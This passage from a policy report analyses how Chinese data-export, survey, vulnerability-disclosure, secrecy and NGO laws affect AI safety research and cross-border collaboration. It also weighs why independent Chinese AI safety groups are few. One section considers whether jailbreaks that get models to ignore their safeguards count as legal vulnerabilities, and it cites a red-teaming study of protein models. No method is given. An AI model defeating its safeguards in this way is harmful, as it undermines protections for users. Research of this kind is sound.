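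The same guidance matters to groups that run fellowships with a foreign partner. Mondaq's *China Cross-border Data Transfer* (2026) explains that the staff exemption does not cover job applicants' CVs, and that a company may not send them to an overseas office that has no part in hiring. By analogy, a foreign institute has a reason to see the relevant parts of fellowship applications if it helps choose the fellows, but not if it only pays their stipends. A few hundred applications would fall below the 100,000 threshold, as long as the group removes any health information before sending them.

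Most AI safety groups also qualify for simplified rules that took effect on 1 September 2026 for anyone handling the data of fewer than 100,000 people. They can use short official checklists for their audits and impact assessments. *化繁为简，合规减负*, a Chinese commentary on the rules, explains that they restate the existing exemptions from the export procedures without relaxing the thresholds. Mondaq therefore overstates the change when it suggests that some small organisations also get a "complete pass" on those procedures. If a transfer needs a security assessment, the provincial office can now draft the conclusion for the CAC to approve, which may save time.

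If a security incident abroad affects data sent from China, the Chinese sender must report it, according to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*. For an ordinary organisation, the deadline can be four hours after it learns of the incident. A Beijing group should therefore require its foreign partners to notify it of any breach immediately.

The law also applies to a foreign institute that collects the data itself, if it offers services to people in China or analyses their behaviour. The institute is supposed to appoint a representative in China and report the name to the authorities. Chinese regulators might never contact a small foreign nonprofit running an online course about this, but they can reach its Chinese partner much more easily.

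### Data about other things

Much of what AI safety researchers exchange, such as code, draft papers and benchmark scores, contains no personal data. The 2024 provisions exempt such data from the export procedures unless it is "important data", and they list academic cooperation among the activities covered. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the CAC emphasised again in its April 2025 guidance that data that is neither personal nor "important" can in principle flow freely.

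Under State Council regulations in force since January 2025, important data is data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Researchers would struggle to tell from this definition alone whether their data qualifies, so Article 2 of the 2024 provisions excuses organisations from applying for a security assessment of important data unless a government department or region has told them that their data is important or has publicly listed it as such.

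This protection should cover most AI safety work, since nobody is likely to have classed records of chatbot refusals as important data. But a team that tests whether models could help attack a power grid may use real information about the grid, which the grid's owner may already have had classed as important. Genetic data and pathogen samples have their own rules. Before accepting a dataset from a company or ministry, a group should ask the supplier in writing whether it has declared any of the data important.

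Free trade zones can ease the rules further by publishing a "negative list" of data that still needs an export procedure. A sender in the zone may export any other data without that procedure. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports that Shanghai expanded its scheme in May 2026. An institute in Lin-gang could benefit, but its university partner elsewhere in the city could not use the institute's address to exempt its own transfers.

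Article 36 of the Data Security Law separately bans anyone in China from giving data stored in the country, even harmless data, to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval from the Chinese authorities. The Personal Information Protection Law has a matching rule for personal data. An organisation that breaks Article 36 can be fined between 100,000 and 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious.

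The ban could affect an AI safety group if, for example, an American court ordered a foundation to produce grant records, some of which are on a server at its Beijing partner. The foundation can hand over its own copies in the United States, but the partner would need approval before sending any more. Sharing research with the British AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no power to punish anyone, should fall outside the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers the European Union's AI Office, which enforces rules on AI developers, because Article 36 does not define "law enforcement". A Chinese evaluator should therefore take advice before answering a formal demand from that office for test records.

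### Surveys and interviews

A survey with a foreign connection needs permission even if it collects no personal data. The National Bureau of Statistics issued the Measures for the Administration of Foreign-Related Surveys in 2004, and Chongqing's statistics bureau still cited them as a basis for its licensing rules in June 2025. The Measures cover surveys that a foreign organisation or individual commissions, pays for or helps to run, and surveys whose data or results go to a foreign party.

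Foreign organisations may not carry out these surveys in the mainland themselves and must use a Chinese organisation that holds a foreign-related survey licence. To get a licence, an organisation must be a legal person whose stated business includes surveys, and in the year before applying it must have completed at least three surveys or earned 300,000 yuan from survey work. A new AI safety group would not meet the last condition, so it would normally hire a licensed survey company.

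The Measures distinguish market surveys, which cover goods and commercial services, from social surveys, which cover everything else. A licensed company can run a market survey without further permission, but each social survey needs its own approval, and officials see the questionnaire as part of that process. The provincial statistics bureau approves surveys within one province, and the national bureau approves those that cover several. A question about which chatbot people prefer to buy belongs in a market survey, but asking whether AI might escape human control almost certainly makes the project a social survey.

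Interviews can also count, because the definition of a social survey covers collecting information by questionnaire, interview or observation, with no minimum number of people. Under a literal reading, a foreign think tank that pays a Beijing researcher to interview ten AI scientists for a report has commissioned a social survey. An ordinary conversation between colleagues at a conference is much further from the definition. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as a visiting scholar who asks 15 people the same list of questions over a month, and the Measures have no exemption for academic research that would settle them.

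### Asking 3,000 adults about AI risk

A nonprofit institute in London that wants to survey 3,000 mainland adults on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe would need a Chinese partner to file the project under the Overseas NGO Law and a licensed survey company to do the fieldwork. If the sample covers the whole country, the National Bureau of Statistics must also approve the questionnaire. Under the law on administrative permits, officials generally have 20 working days from accepting the application to decide, and they may be able to extend this by ten.

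The approved questionnaire must show the licence number, the approving body and the approval number, and state that taking part is voluntary. Respondents who read that a government bureau approved the survey may be less willing to say that the government handles AI badly. The institute should report this limitation when it compares the results with those from other countries.

In the first version, the survey asks about age group, education, province and attitudes to AI. In China, the company removes names and phone numbers and deletes the key linking them to the answers. If nobody can identify the respondents from the remaining data, the export rules do not apply to it. The institute gets all 3,000 sets of answers and can run its own statistical analysis.

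If the institute instead asks for phone numbers so that it can contact the same people a year later, the answers become personal data. The survey's 3,000 people are far below the 100,000 threshold for a standard contract or certification, but the company still needs to obtain separate consent and write the impact assessment. It should also check its total for the year, because if it has already exported the ordinary data of 98,000 people for other clients, the survey would bring the total to 101,000 and the company would need a standard contract or certification.

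In the second version, the institute adds questions about religion and mental health to learn whether faith or anxiety affects how people think about catastrophe. These answers are sensitive personal data when linked to phone numbers. The 100,000-person exemption does not cover such data, so sending even a few hundred records abroad would require a standard contract or certification. The company must tell respondents why it needs to send these answers abroad and how that could affect them. Sending records on 10,000 or more people would require a security assessment.

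| What leaves China | Export procedure |
|---|---|
| Percentages and summary tables | None |
| 3,000 sets of anonymised answers | None |
| 3,000 sets with phone numbers but no sensitive answers | None, if the sender's yearly total stays below 100,000 |
| The same with answers on religion or mental health | Standard contract or certification |

The simplest solution is for the company to keep the phone numbers in China, match the two years' answers there, and send only anonymised results abroad, including those on religion and mental health. Removing phone numbers does not always make people anonymous, though. A record of a female professor of machine learning, aged 60 to 64, in a small province may identify her to anyone in the field. The company could combine several provinces or leave out occupations before it sends the file.

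A survey done for a foreign client still needs approval, whatever kind of data it collects. Morgan Lewis also warns that foreign nonprofits face particular scrutiny when they send sensitive personal data or important data abroad.

### Results of model tests

If testing a model reveals a software flaw, another set of rules applies. The industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry issued provisions on security vulnerabilities in July 2021, effective that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) describes how the three share responsibility. The provisions apply to companies that make network products (hardware and software) and to people who look for flaws in them.

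A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The provisions set no such deadline for researchers, but encourage them to tell the maker about flaws they find. Researchers generally may not publish the details of a flaw before the maker has released a fix, a restriction that The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* called controversial. If earlier publication is necessary, researchers must first assess it with the maker and report to the ministries.

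Article 9 also bars researchers from giving details of undisclosed vulnerabilities to any organisation or person overseas except the product's maker. A Beijing team that finds a flaw in an American company's software may report it to that company, but may not share the report with a British research institute until the flaw is public.

It is unclear whether a "jailbreak", a way of getting a language model to ignore its safeguards, counts as a vulnerability under these provisions. They do not define "vulnerability", and no published decision by a court or by any of the three issuing bodies appears to settle this. The industry ministry, which has general responsibility for managing vulnerabilities, would be the obvious body to ask.

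There is a good argument that some jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities under the 2021 provisions. Chinese national standards describe vulnerabilities broadly, as exploitable defects or weak points that arise in the design, testing or operation of a product or service. Safeguards are part of a model's design, and a user who gets round them is exploiting a weakness. China's national computer emergency response centre also counted weaknesses specific to language models as vulnerabilities, alongside ordinary software flaws, when it published the results of a public test of AI products in September 2025. However, neither the standards nor the test results are an interpretation of the 2021 provisions.

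The opposing argument starts with how officials classify AI incidents. Guidelines issued in September 2025 by TC260, the main standards body for AI security, classify harmful output under "content security" and list cyberattacks separately, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter. The guidelines' examples of content incidents include a chatbot that explains how to hack a computer. The 2021 provisions are also written for products whose maker can release a fix. No single company can fix a jailbreak that works on models from ten companies, and an openly released model may have thousands of copies that nobody can update.

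The second argument is stronger for general research findings, and the first is stronger for a specific method of breaking into a working product. The ban on sharing vulnerabilities probably does not apply to a finding that a model complied with 12 per cent of dangerous requests, because nobody could learn from it how to defeat the model. A flaw that exposes other users' conversations is a vulnerability under any interpretation. An unpublished method that reliably defeats a named Chinese chatbot's safeguards falls between these two cases, and a Beijing group would be unwise to send it to a foreign partner before telling the developer.

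Researchers have continued to work across the border on related problems. AI Safety in China describes SafeProtein, a project in which researchers at Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang, Stanford and Princeton universities tested whether AI models of proteins would generate harmful ones. Their attacks succeeded up to 70 per cent of the time. The Chinese and American researchers presumably discussed the method before they published it, which suggests they did not think the provisions forbade such discussions, though officials might rule differently.

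The revised Cybersecurity Law matters most to groups that run their own testing platforms or websites. Since January 2026, fines have depended on the harm done, up to 10 million yuan for the most serious failures to protect a network. An organisation that promptly corrects a minor violation before it does any harm can receive a lighter penalty or none. Updated police powers to inspect networks and data took effect on 1 October 2026. According to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026), police can remotely test some systems for flaws after giving three days' notice.

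Foreign partners also face a wider risk. According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the old law allowed China to freeze the assets of foreigners who attacked its critical infrastructure, while the new one covers any overseas conduct that endangers the country's cybersecurity. A foreign institute that tests a model by running a copy on its own computers faces little risk from this change. It would face more if it attacked a Chinese company's live service without permission.

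The revision also added an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China points out that the article belongs to a chapter about what the government will support, and creates no new binding duties for developers. Compulsory risk assessments and ethics audits may still follow from it, and Mondaq advises companies to expect them.

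### Conversations and documents

For policy researchers, the greatest uncertainty comes from the laws on spying and secrets. The old Counter-Espionage Law covered stealing or illegally providing state secrets and intelligence. The revised version, which took effect on 1 July 2023, also covers "other documents, data, materials or items" that relate to national security and interests. It does not define "national security and interests", and it can apply even if no foreign spy agency is involved.

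Espionage that is not serious enough to be a crime can bring up to 15 days' detention and a fine. Under the Criminal Law, illegally providing state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison. Especially serious cases carry ten years to life, and a court can impose the death penalty if the harm is particularly grave. A 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court defines intelligence as matters that concern national security and interests and are not yet public, or should not be public under official rules, so information can qualify even if it is not marked secret.

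State secrets can concern science and technology, and an authorised body classifies them at one of three levels. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since 1 May 2024, adds two provisions that matter to researchers. One requires state bodies to protect data that becomes secret only when combined. The other, Article 64, requires them to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. The law leaves the details to separate measures.

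Article 64 imposes duties on government bodies and other official units, so it does not by itself make it a crime for an outsider to hear a work secret. It probably mainly affects people who might share one. An official who used to send a draft AI standard to a trusted researcher for comment now has a reason to refuse, because almost any draft could have some adverse effect if it leaked. University staff who advise ministries are in a similar position.

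A researcher at an independent Beijing group who sits on a committee that writes AI safety standards might email a colleague in Washington describing a draft that nobody has marked as classified. If the committee has opened the draft for public comment, she has sent nothing secret. If it has not, the draft may be a work secret, and she may have broken the committee's rules. If the draft also reveals how the government would respond to a cyberattack on the power grid, an official could argue that it is intelligence. She may have no way to tell which category applies.

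Research on published laws, company reports and scientific papers is much safer, and a researcher can reduce the risk further by saving a dated copy of each source. The provision on combined data still leaves a small doubt. A foreign-funded map of every laboratory that does military AI research could cause concern even if each entry came from a public website, though a comparison of how companies test their chatbots for dangerous advice is unlikely to do so.

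### Security, and the cost of vague terms

The Chinese government presents its data rules as a way to make transfers both secure and easier. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024) emphasised the exemptions when the 2024 provisions came out, and *China announces certification program to regulate data transfer* (Zou, 2025) quotes the aims of security and ease for the certification scheme. Other countries also restrict exports of personal data and punish people who pass secrets to foreigners. The revision of the Counter-Espionage Law responded in part to cyberattacks on state bodies, which are a problem for any government.

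The rules on sending personal data abroad have become easier. Under the 2022 measures (translated into English in Creemers 2022, *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures*), a sender needed a security assessment once it had exported the data of 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. The 2024 provisions raised that figure to 1 million and shortened the counting period, and they helped small groups even more. In late 2023, a group sending 300 workshop participants' details abroad generally had to sign and file a standard contract, but since March 2024 it has needed no procedure if the details are not sensitive.

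The objection that vague terms deter lawful exchange applies much more to the security laws than to the data export rules. A survey company can count its respondents, but a policy researcher has no comparable way to measure whether a conversation affects the "national interest". The researcher also risks a heavier penalty for a mistake, which may include prison. A cautious university can refuse a legal project without being punished. Clearer export thresholds do little to help the researcher, because complying with them is no defence to a charge of illegally providing intelligence.

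The government could reduce this uncertainty without weakening the ban on spying. It could publish examples of research that the law allows, as the CAC has done for hotel bookings and CVs. An exemption for published information and ordinary academic discussion would help AI safety researchers more than another increase in the number of people whose data they may export.

### Evidence of the effect on research

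The best-documented effects are on business. In 2023 Beijing's statistics bureau penalised the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, for carrying out 37 foreign-related surveys without approval. The fine and confiscated income came to about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million). The case shows that officials are willing to apply the survey rules to research very different from opinion polling. Police had raided the firm's Beijing office and detained its Chinese staff earlier that year, so the missing approvals may not have been the authorities' only concern.

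Regulators have also begun to punish unlawful data exports. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) covers the fine on Ctrip, one of China's largest travel companies. Mondaq reports that in 2025 the authorities penalised Dior's Shanghai company for sending customer data to Paris without a valid procedure, adequate notice or separate consent. Both cases involve consumer businesses, so they are weak evidence of the risk to a small research group that sends a few hundred records.

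The clearest change in academia began in April 2023, when CNKI, the main database of Chinese scholarly work, cut off many foreign universities from parts of its collection, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Notices to libraries cited the 2022 measures on data exports. The cutoff made it harder to study China from abroad, even for scholars who never visited or contacted anyone there. AI policy researchers also lost a source, although the most important Chinese papers on AI safety are usually free and in English.

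Fear of the authorities predates these laws. Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 foreign China scholars in 2018. About 9 per cent said the authorities had questioned them informally in the previous ten years, and 5 per cent reported trouble getting a visa. Most said self-censorship was a concern in their field. The survey covers all China studies, including subjects much more sensitive than model testing, and it was done too early to measure the effect of the later laws. But the results suggest that caution extends well beyond the people officials approach.

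The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. The report did not link the advice to any particular law or mention AI safety groups.

There appears to be no public case of officials using the data, survey, vulnerability or secrecy rules against an AI safety group. Contact with foreigners has also continued openly. In 2025 Concordia AI hosted a delegation from a United Nations disarmament institute's programme at its Beijing office, joined the US-based international body Partnership on AI, and took part in foreign podcasts and panels. Such meetings and public discussions carry less legal risk than sharing unpublished data.

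The rules could have stopped many smaller projects without leaving much evidence. A professor who decides not to answer a foreign researcher's email leaves no record, and a survey that a university's lawyers block has no results to publish. A study that asked Chinese and foreign AI safety researchers which joint projects they had abandoned, and why, would help measure this. If foreigners paid for the study, it would need a licensed survey company and official approval.

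## How the rules are enforced and how much they explain

The authorities have published few penalties under the Overseas NGO Law. Much of its effect seems to come from Chinese partners declining to cooperate and foreign organisations leaving, so it is hard to judge how much the law explains the small number of independent AI safety groups in the mainland. Other causes may include a shortage of people who can deal with both Western funders and Chinese researchers, and the ability of universities and state-backed bodies to take over the same work.

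### Published penalties

In January 2019, police in Shenzhen detained Cheung Kam Hung for three days. Cheung ran Rainbow China, a Hong Kong nonprofit that supports LGBT people and people with HIV in the mainland. He was on his way to Fujian province for work and had not filed a temporary activity. ChinaFile's *What Happens if a Foreign NGO Violates the Law?* described this as the only case ChinaFile knew of in which the authorities had formally used the Foreign NGO Law to punish an NGO's employee. Police in Wuhan, hundreds of miles from both Shenzhen and Fujian, issued his deportation notice, according to ChinaFile's *First Case of Administrative Detention Linked to Foreign NGO Law*. This suggests that police in different provinces may share information about foreign NGOs, though nobody has explained Wuhan's role in the case.

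The Hong Kong press revealed Cheung's detention, and the government did not announce a penalty itself until that November. Foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang then said Beijing police had punished Asia Catalyst, an American NGO, and some of the people involved in its work. Geng said the group had worked in China in March 2018 without registering or filing, but he did not describe the work or the penalty. ChinaFile's *Chinese Government Says It Has Punished U.S. NGO Under Foreign NGO Law* notes that Asia Catalyst had also filed a temporary activity to start in July 2018, which appeared in the police database and then disappeared. This later filing did not protect the group from a penalty for its earlier work.

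In April 2021, police in Garze, a Tibetan area of Sichuan, acted against Nying-Jey Projects, an Australian charity that supported students, nuns and monks. Global Times' *Australia-based NGO shut down in SW China for conducting activities without registration* (2021) reports that the person in charge received an administrative warning, the lightest penalty available. ChinaFile could not tell whether the police objected to the lack of an office or the lack of a filing (*Police Issue Administrative Warning to Australian NGO, Global Times Reports*, 2021).

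The authorities can also turn to laws with heavier penalties. After police detained the Canadian Michael Kovrig in December 2018, a foreign ministry spokesman at first mentioned the Overseas NGO Law but later spoke only of national security. In July 2019, police detained three activists from Changsha Funeng, a Chinese public interest group, and later arrested them for subversion, as ChinaFile recorded. A count of penalties under only the Overseas NGO Law would leave out both cases.

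None of these cases concerned AI, but that is weak evidence that AI safety groups face little risk. ChinaFile stopped tracking the law in August 2022, before Concordia AI published the first issue of its newsletter. The published cases suggest that police choose their targets partly by subject, since LGBT rights and Tibet were already sensitive. But the offence could apply to groups working on any subject, and a foreign AI safety nonprofit that paid a researcher in Beijing without a filing would be breaking the same rule as Asia Catalyst.

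### Pressure without a penalty

Officials often apply pressure without using formal powers. Police or state security officers may invite someone for an informal talk, known as "drinking tea", which normally leaves no public record. ICNL reports that officials have also pressured organisations through their landlords and utility companies, and that the Ministry of State Security set up an office to monitor Chinese and foreign NGOs.

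Local campaigns can be cruder. ChinaFile's *County in Yunnan Cleans Up Foreign NGOs and Foundations* translates a notice from Shizong County that lists a "clean-up" of foreign NGOs and foundations among its measures against two "evil cults". Police in Beijing or Shanghai, who deal with hundreds of registered offices, are unlikely to see a foreign research institute this way, but officials in a rural county could view a group that wanted to run AI courses there with the same suspicion.

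Some police have been more helpful than NGOs feared. Several organisations told ChinaFile that officers seemed to understand how hard it was to find a supervising unit. World Animal Protection, which had worked in China since 2007, did not register its office until two years after the law took effect. *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society* also finds that the police ministry was more accommodating than people had expected. However, it reports that, to avoid police attention, some Chinese partners had limited or ended their work with foreign organisations before the law took effect.

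ChinaFile concluded in 2022 that official discretion was "a feature, not a bug", because it let local officials keep out certain organisations or subjects without the government having to write those limits into law. A founder therefore can't learn from the text of the law how officials will treat AI safety, and one group's good experience in Shanghai may not help another in Beijing.

### Organisations that left or changed

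*Why foreign NGOs are struggling with new Chinese law* (Gan, June 2017) reported that only about 1 per cent of the foreign NGOs thought to be working in the mainland had registered. Many later filed temporary activities instead. *Visually Understanding the Data on Foreign NGO Representative Offices and Temporary Activities* (Batke, 2022) counted 611 offices and 4,257 temporary activity filings up to June 2022. *Transcript* (Kuo, 2025), a podcast interview with the law professor Mark Sidel, gives totals of 779 office registrations and more than 6,600 filings by January 2025.

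If the counts are comparable, at least 113 offices have closed since the law took effect. Adding the 62 offices registered in 2025 to the 779 gives 841, but Morgan Lewis counted only 728 in March 2026. Closures were rare at first. ChinaFile found two in the law's first two years and seven in the first eight months of 2019.

Few of these closures can be traced to the police. ChinaFile's *List of De-Registered Representative Offices* (2022) includes the Li Ka Shing Foundation, a Hong Kong charity that had funded health, education and poverty relief throughout the mainland. A South Korean shipbuilding suppliers' association and a Japanese regional trade centre also closed offices, but they could easily have had commercial reasons to leave.

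Sidel sorts foreign organisations into survivors, hibernators, regionalisers, work-arounders and leavers. In Kuo's summary, some adapted to local conditions, while others moved their activities to neighbouring places, became social enterprises or quietly withdrew. An AI safety nonprofit that runs its China programme from Singapore would be a regionaliser, so it would not appear in the count of mainland offices, although it might still do useful work with Chinese researchers.

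The growth in registrations also does not show which kinds of organisations registered. According to ChinaFile, trade and industry associations accounted for nearly 80 per cent of new offices in 2021. About half of temporary activities since 2017 had some connection with education. The total could therefore rise even while the number of foreign policy institutes and grantmakers fell.

### What happened to grants and small groups

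The best statistical evidence comes from *Enforcing Boundaries* (Ye and Heiss, 2024), a draft study of all 593 foreign NGOs that registered offices between 2017 and 2021. Ye and Heiss measured each NGO's freedom to operate by the number of provinces in which it could work. They modelled how that number varied with the NGO's subject, whether its mission was local and when it registered, and compared two environmental NGOs in more detail. They conclude that an NGO's subject, its mission and its existing relationships with local officials all influence how freely it can operate.

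Because relationships matter, a new AI safety organisation is at a disadvantage, even if officials like its subject. But the study covers only organisations that the police had accepted. It leaves out those that never applied or had left, and it does not analyse temporary activities. The number of provinces is also a poor measure of an AI institute's freedom, because the institute might need to work only in Beijing.

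Earlier research on Oxfam, also cited by Ye and Heiss, shows how small groups can lose support even when a foreign funder stays. The official figures count Oxfam's 2017 registration as a success, but Oxfam registered only after its proposed supervising unit had made it stop working with other organisations and local agencies.

Interviews give a better picture of what happened to grants. The University of Nottingham's *Ford Foundation Project* summarises its researchers' 17 anonymous case studies of European organisations. One organisation had to end its China work and close its small grants programme. Another concentrated on fewer, more trusted partners. A third found that its Chinese partners could largely dictate the terms and the price, even though it was paying. One planned to stay permanently despite the restrictions.

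These cases can't show how common each response was, but it makes sense that small grants would be affected first. A filing takes about as much work for a $5,000 grant as for a $500,000 one, and a university has little reason to do the paperwork for a small sum. A new AI safety group of two or three people would most likely seek a small grant.

Funders with enough staff could adapt. CAF America, which makes international grants for American donors, says it restructured its grantmaking to China and was among the first to resume it lawfully. The claim comes from the organisation's own publicity, but it is good evidence that the law did not end American grants to China altogether.

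ICNL does not name or count the foreign NGOs that can no longer lawfully fund unregistered or company-registered groups, so readers cannot tell from its account how much money those groups lost. According to Fulda, who studies Chinese civil society, such figures are scarce because foundations say little about their grants in China, and because some Party members' strong disapproval of foreign money makes Chinese groups reluctant to discuss their funding with researchers.

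Some of the decline began before the law. Made in China Journal's *The Rise of Foundations* (2017) notes that the Global Fund, which funds work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, withdrew from China in 2013. The Ford Foundation had also changed its funding so that less than a third went to grassroots groups. Later, the pandemic cut travel and events. ChinaFile's *A Look Back at Foreign NGOs in China in 2020* (2021) could not separate the pandemic's effect from the effects of tighter political control or worse foreign relations.

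The U.S.-Asia Law Institute makes the broadest claim about the damage, arguing that political and educational restrictions, together with the law, have "shut down most collaborations" with foreign universities, nonprofits and foundations. It wrote this around the law's fifth anniversary, when China's borders were still largely closed. The claim fits policy research and foundation grants better than machine learning, where Chinese and American university teams have continued to publish together on AI safety.

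### Three explanations for the shortage of groups

ICNL's account of Chinese nonprofits in general suggests a legal reason why there are few independent AI safety groups. A small group that cannot register as a nonprofit loses direct access to foreign grants and has more trouble raising money in China. Political risk may also keep professors and donors away.

Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, blamed a shortage of people. Lao Mein wrote in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* that the field lacked "interfaces", meaning people who could deal with both Chinese technical researchers and Western effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many early funders of AI safety came from it.

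The third explanation is that universities and state-backed bodies absorb the people and projects that might otherwise form independent groups. Singer and colleagues' account of CnAISDA, which experts built from existing institutions, supports this idea, though they do not set out to explain the lack of independent groups. An expert at Tsinghua who already has a salary, students and access to ministers has little to gain from founding a nonprofit.

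### The 2023 assessment and its replies

Lao Mein wrote from inside China but had limited experience of the field. In a follow-up, *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023), Lao Mein said they had completed only one semester of graduate study and wanted to enter AI safety. They guessed that 10 to 20 people had AI safety jobs in China, most of them expatriates, and that fewer than ten did technical alignment work.

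The most concrete evidence in the first post is about CSAGI, a small technical group. According to Lao Mein, its founder paid for everything himself and could not work out how to get Western nonprofit funding. Lao Mein did not know why Chinese effective altruists had not funded it, but suspected that each side was waiting for the other to make contact. In the replies, someone from CSAGI confirmed that a lack of money was slowing its research. Another reader asked whether it had approached China's effective altruists, who had said they would be interested in funding it.

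This exchange supports the idea that funders and researchers were failing to find each other, but it does not rule out a legal obstacle. Neither of Lao Mein's posts mentions the Overseas NGO Law, and a founder who cannot "navigate" foreign funding might be struggling with the language, the funder's expectations or the lack of a lawful way to receive a grant.

Lao Mein also argued that Chinese people regard altruism as naive, so AI safety should dissociate itself from effective altruism and attract researchers with good salaries. Several readers disagreed. One complained that the post had almost no evidence or links. A Chinese reader who had left the country by 2015 said that many young people there did want to do good, and that a Chinese magazine's interview with them about AI safety had drawn more than 100,000 views and only positive comments. But this reader agreed that the lack of people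 who could work with both sides was a major bottleneck. Another reader estimated that about ten people had been trying to build the field for a few years and needed money and, especially, talent.

When a reader asked how the government would respond to a well-funded safety project, Lao Mein expected it to do nothing because it did not care about AI safety. The government has since backed CnAISDA, and in September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI. Given these changes, officials would now be less likely to ignore a large foreign grant.

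The estimate of 10 to 20 people is also out of date. Since 2023, Beijing has gained a safety institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for severe risks, and 17 companies have promised to fund safety teams. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a safety department. Most of this growth was in state-backed bodies and companies, so a general shortage of Chinese researchers willing to work on safety can no longer explain why there are so few independent groups. Researchers who can also win Western grants may still be scarce.

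### How well each explanation fits

Concordia AI's record is evidence against the strong claim that legal rules make independent work impossible. In 2025 it published a risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and hosted a United Nations delegation in Beijing. Between late May and the end of October 2026, it published at least 12 newsletter posts, including a quarterly report on model risks and its annual report on AI safety in China. Its account of its forum at the World AI Conference featured Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, among others.

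This evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that the law keeps such groups few and limits how they are funded. Concordia AI has earned consulting fees from companies, and a group that depended on foreign grants would have had a harder time. Its success may therefore show that the law favours groups with paying clients, but this is uncertain because its full list of funders is not public.

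AI Governance Exchange fits poorly with both of the other explanations. Its founders were the kind of people Lao Mein said were missing, and no Chinese institution had absorbed their project. They still chose Singapore, at first citing Chinese controls on nonprofits and later citing independence from both governments. But this is one small group, and neither Concordia AI nor FAR.AI has publicly linked its Singapore office to Chinese law.

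Absorption best explains where the growth has occurred since 2023. Chinese donors may be reinforcing it. Caixin Global's *China's Charities Contract for First Time as Donors Turn to Universities* (2026) reports that donations to Chinese foundations fell 15 per cent in 2024, to 108.8 billion yuan. A huge overseas gift of goods had inflated the 2023 figure, but cash donations also fell, by 12 per cent. If donors increasingly prefer universities, an independent safety group will find it harder to replace foreign grants with Chinese ones.

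The law itself, though, encourages researchers to join universities by giving universities easier access to foreign partners. Some who would prefer to run their own group may join a university because independence is legally difficult. Counting where people work doesn't distinguish them from researchers who simply wanted a professorship.

Current evidence suggests that the law better explains why independent groups have trouble using foreign grants than why so few people try to start such groups. The shortage of go-betweens was a plausible cause in 2023 and may still matter for technical groups like CSAGI. The resources and influence that state institutions offer explain the growth of safety work inside them better than either the law or the shortage does.

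### Evidence that could separate them

The field was too small before the law to compare the number of independent AI safety groups before and after 2017. Other comparisons could help because each explanation predicts a different result.

| What to examine | If foreign funding rules are the main cause | If go-betweens are scarce | If institutions absorb the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent AI groups that use only Chinese money | Many more than in AI safety | Many more than in AI safety | Few |
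| Foreign technology nonprofits in Shanghai after the new policies | More new offices than in similar cities | Little change | Little change |
| Applications to foreign AI safety funders | Good projects fail for legal reasons | Few applications, or ones that misjudge what funders want | Few applications, mostly from universities |

The comparison with groups that need no foreign money should cover work such as AI education, ethics and support for disabled users. If many independent groups do this work with Chinese donations, universities are not taking on all of it. If few do, the rules on foreign money are probably not the main reason independent AI safety groups are rare. Difficulty in registering as a domestic nonprofit could make both kinds of group rare, so researchers would need to find out which groups had tried to register.

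Shanghai is a better place to test the effect of the supervising unit requirement, because the Pudong policy of January 2025 and the Lin-gang policy of January 2026 were meant to make the requirement easier to meet. Researchers could compare new technology offices there with those in Beijing and Guangdong over several years. They would need to exclude trade associations and organisations that had moved from another city to claim the subsidies.

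Funders could provide the most direct evidence with little effort by publishing how many applications they receive from the mainland, how many they reject or abandon for legal reasons, and how many come from universities. They could do this without naming applicants. These figures would not include founders who never applied, so someone would also need to interview Chinese researchers who considered starting a group and decided against it.
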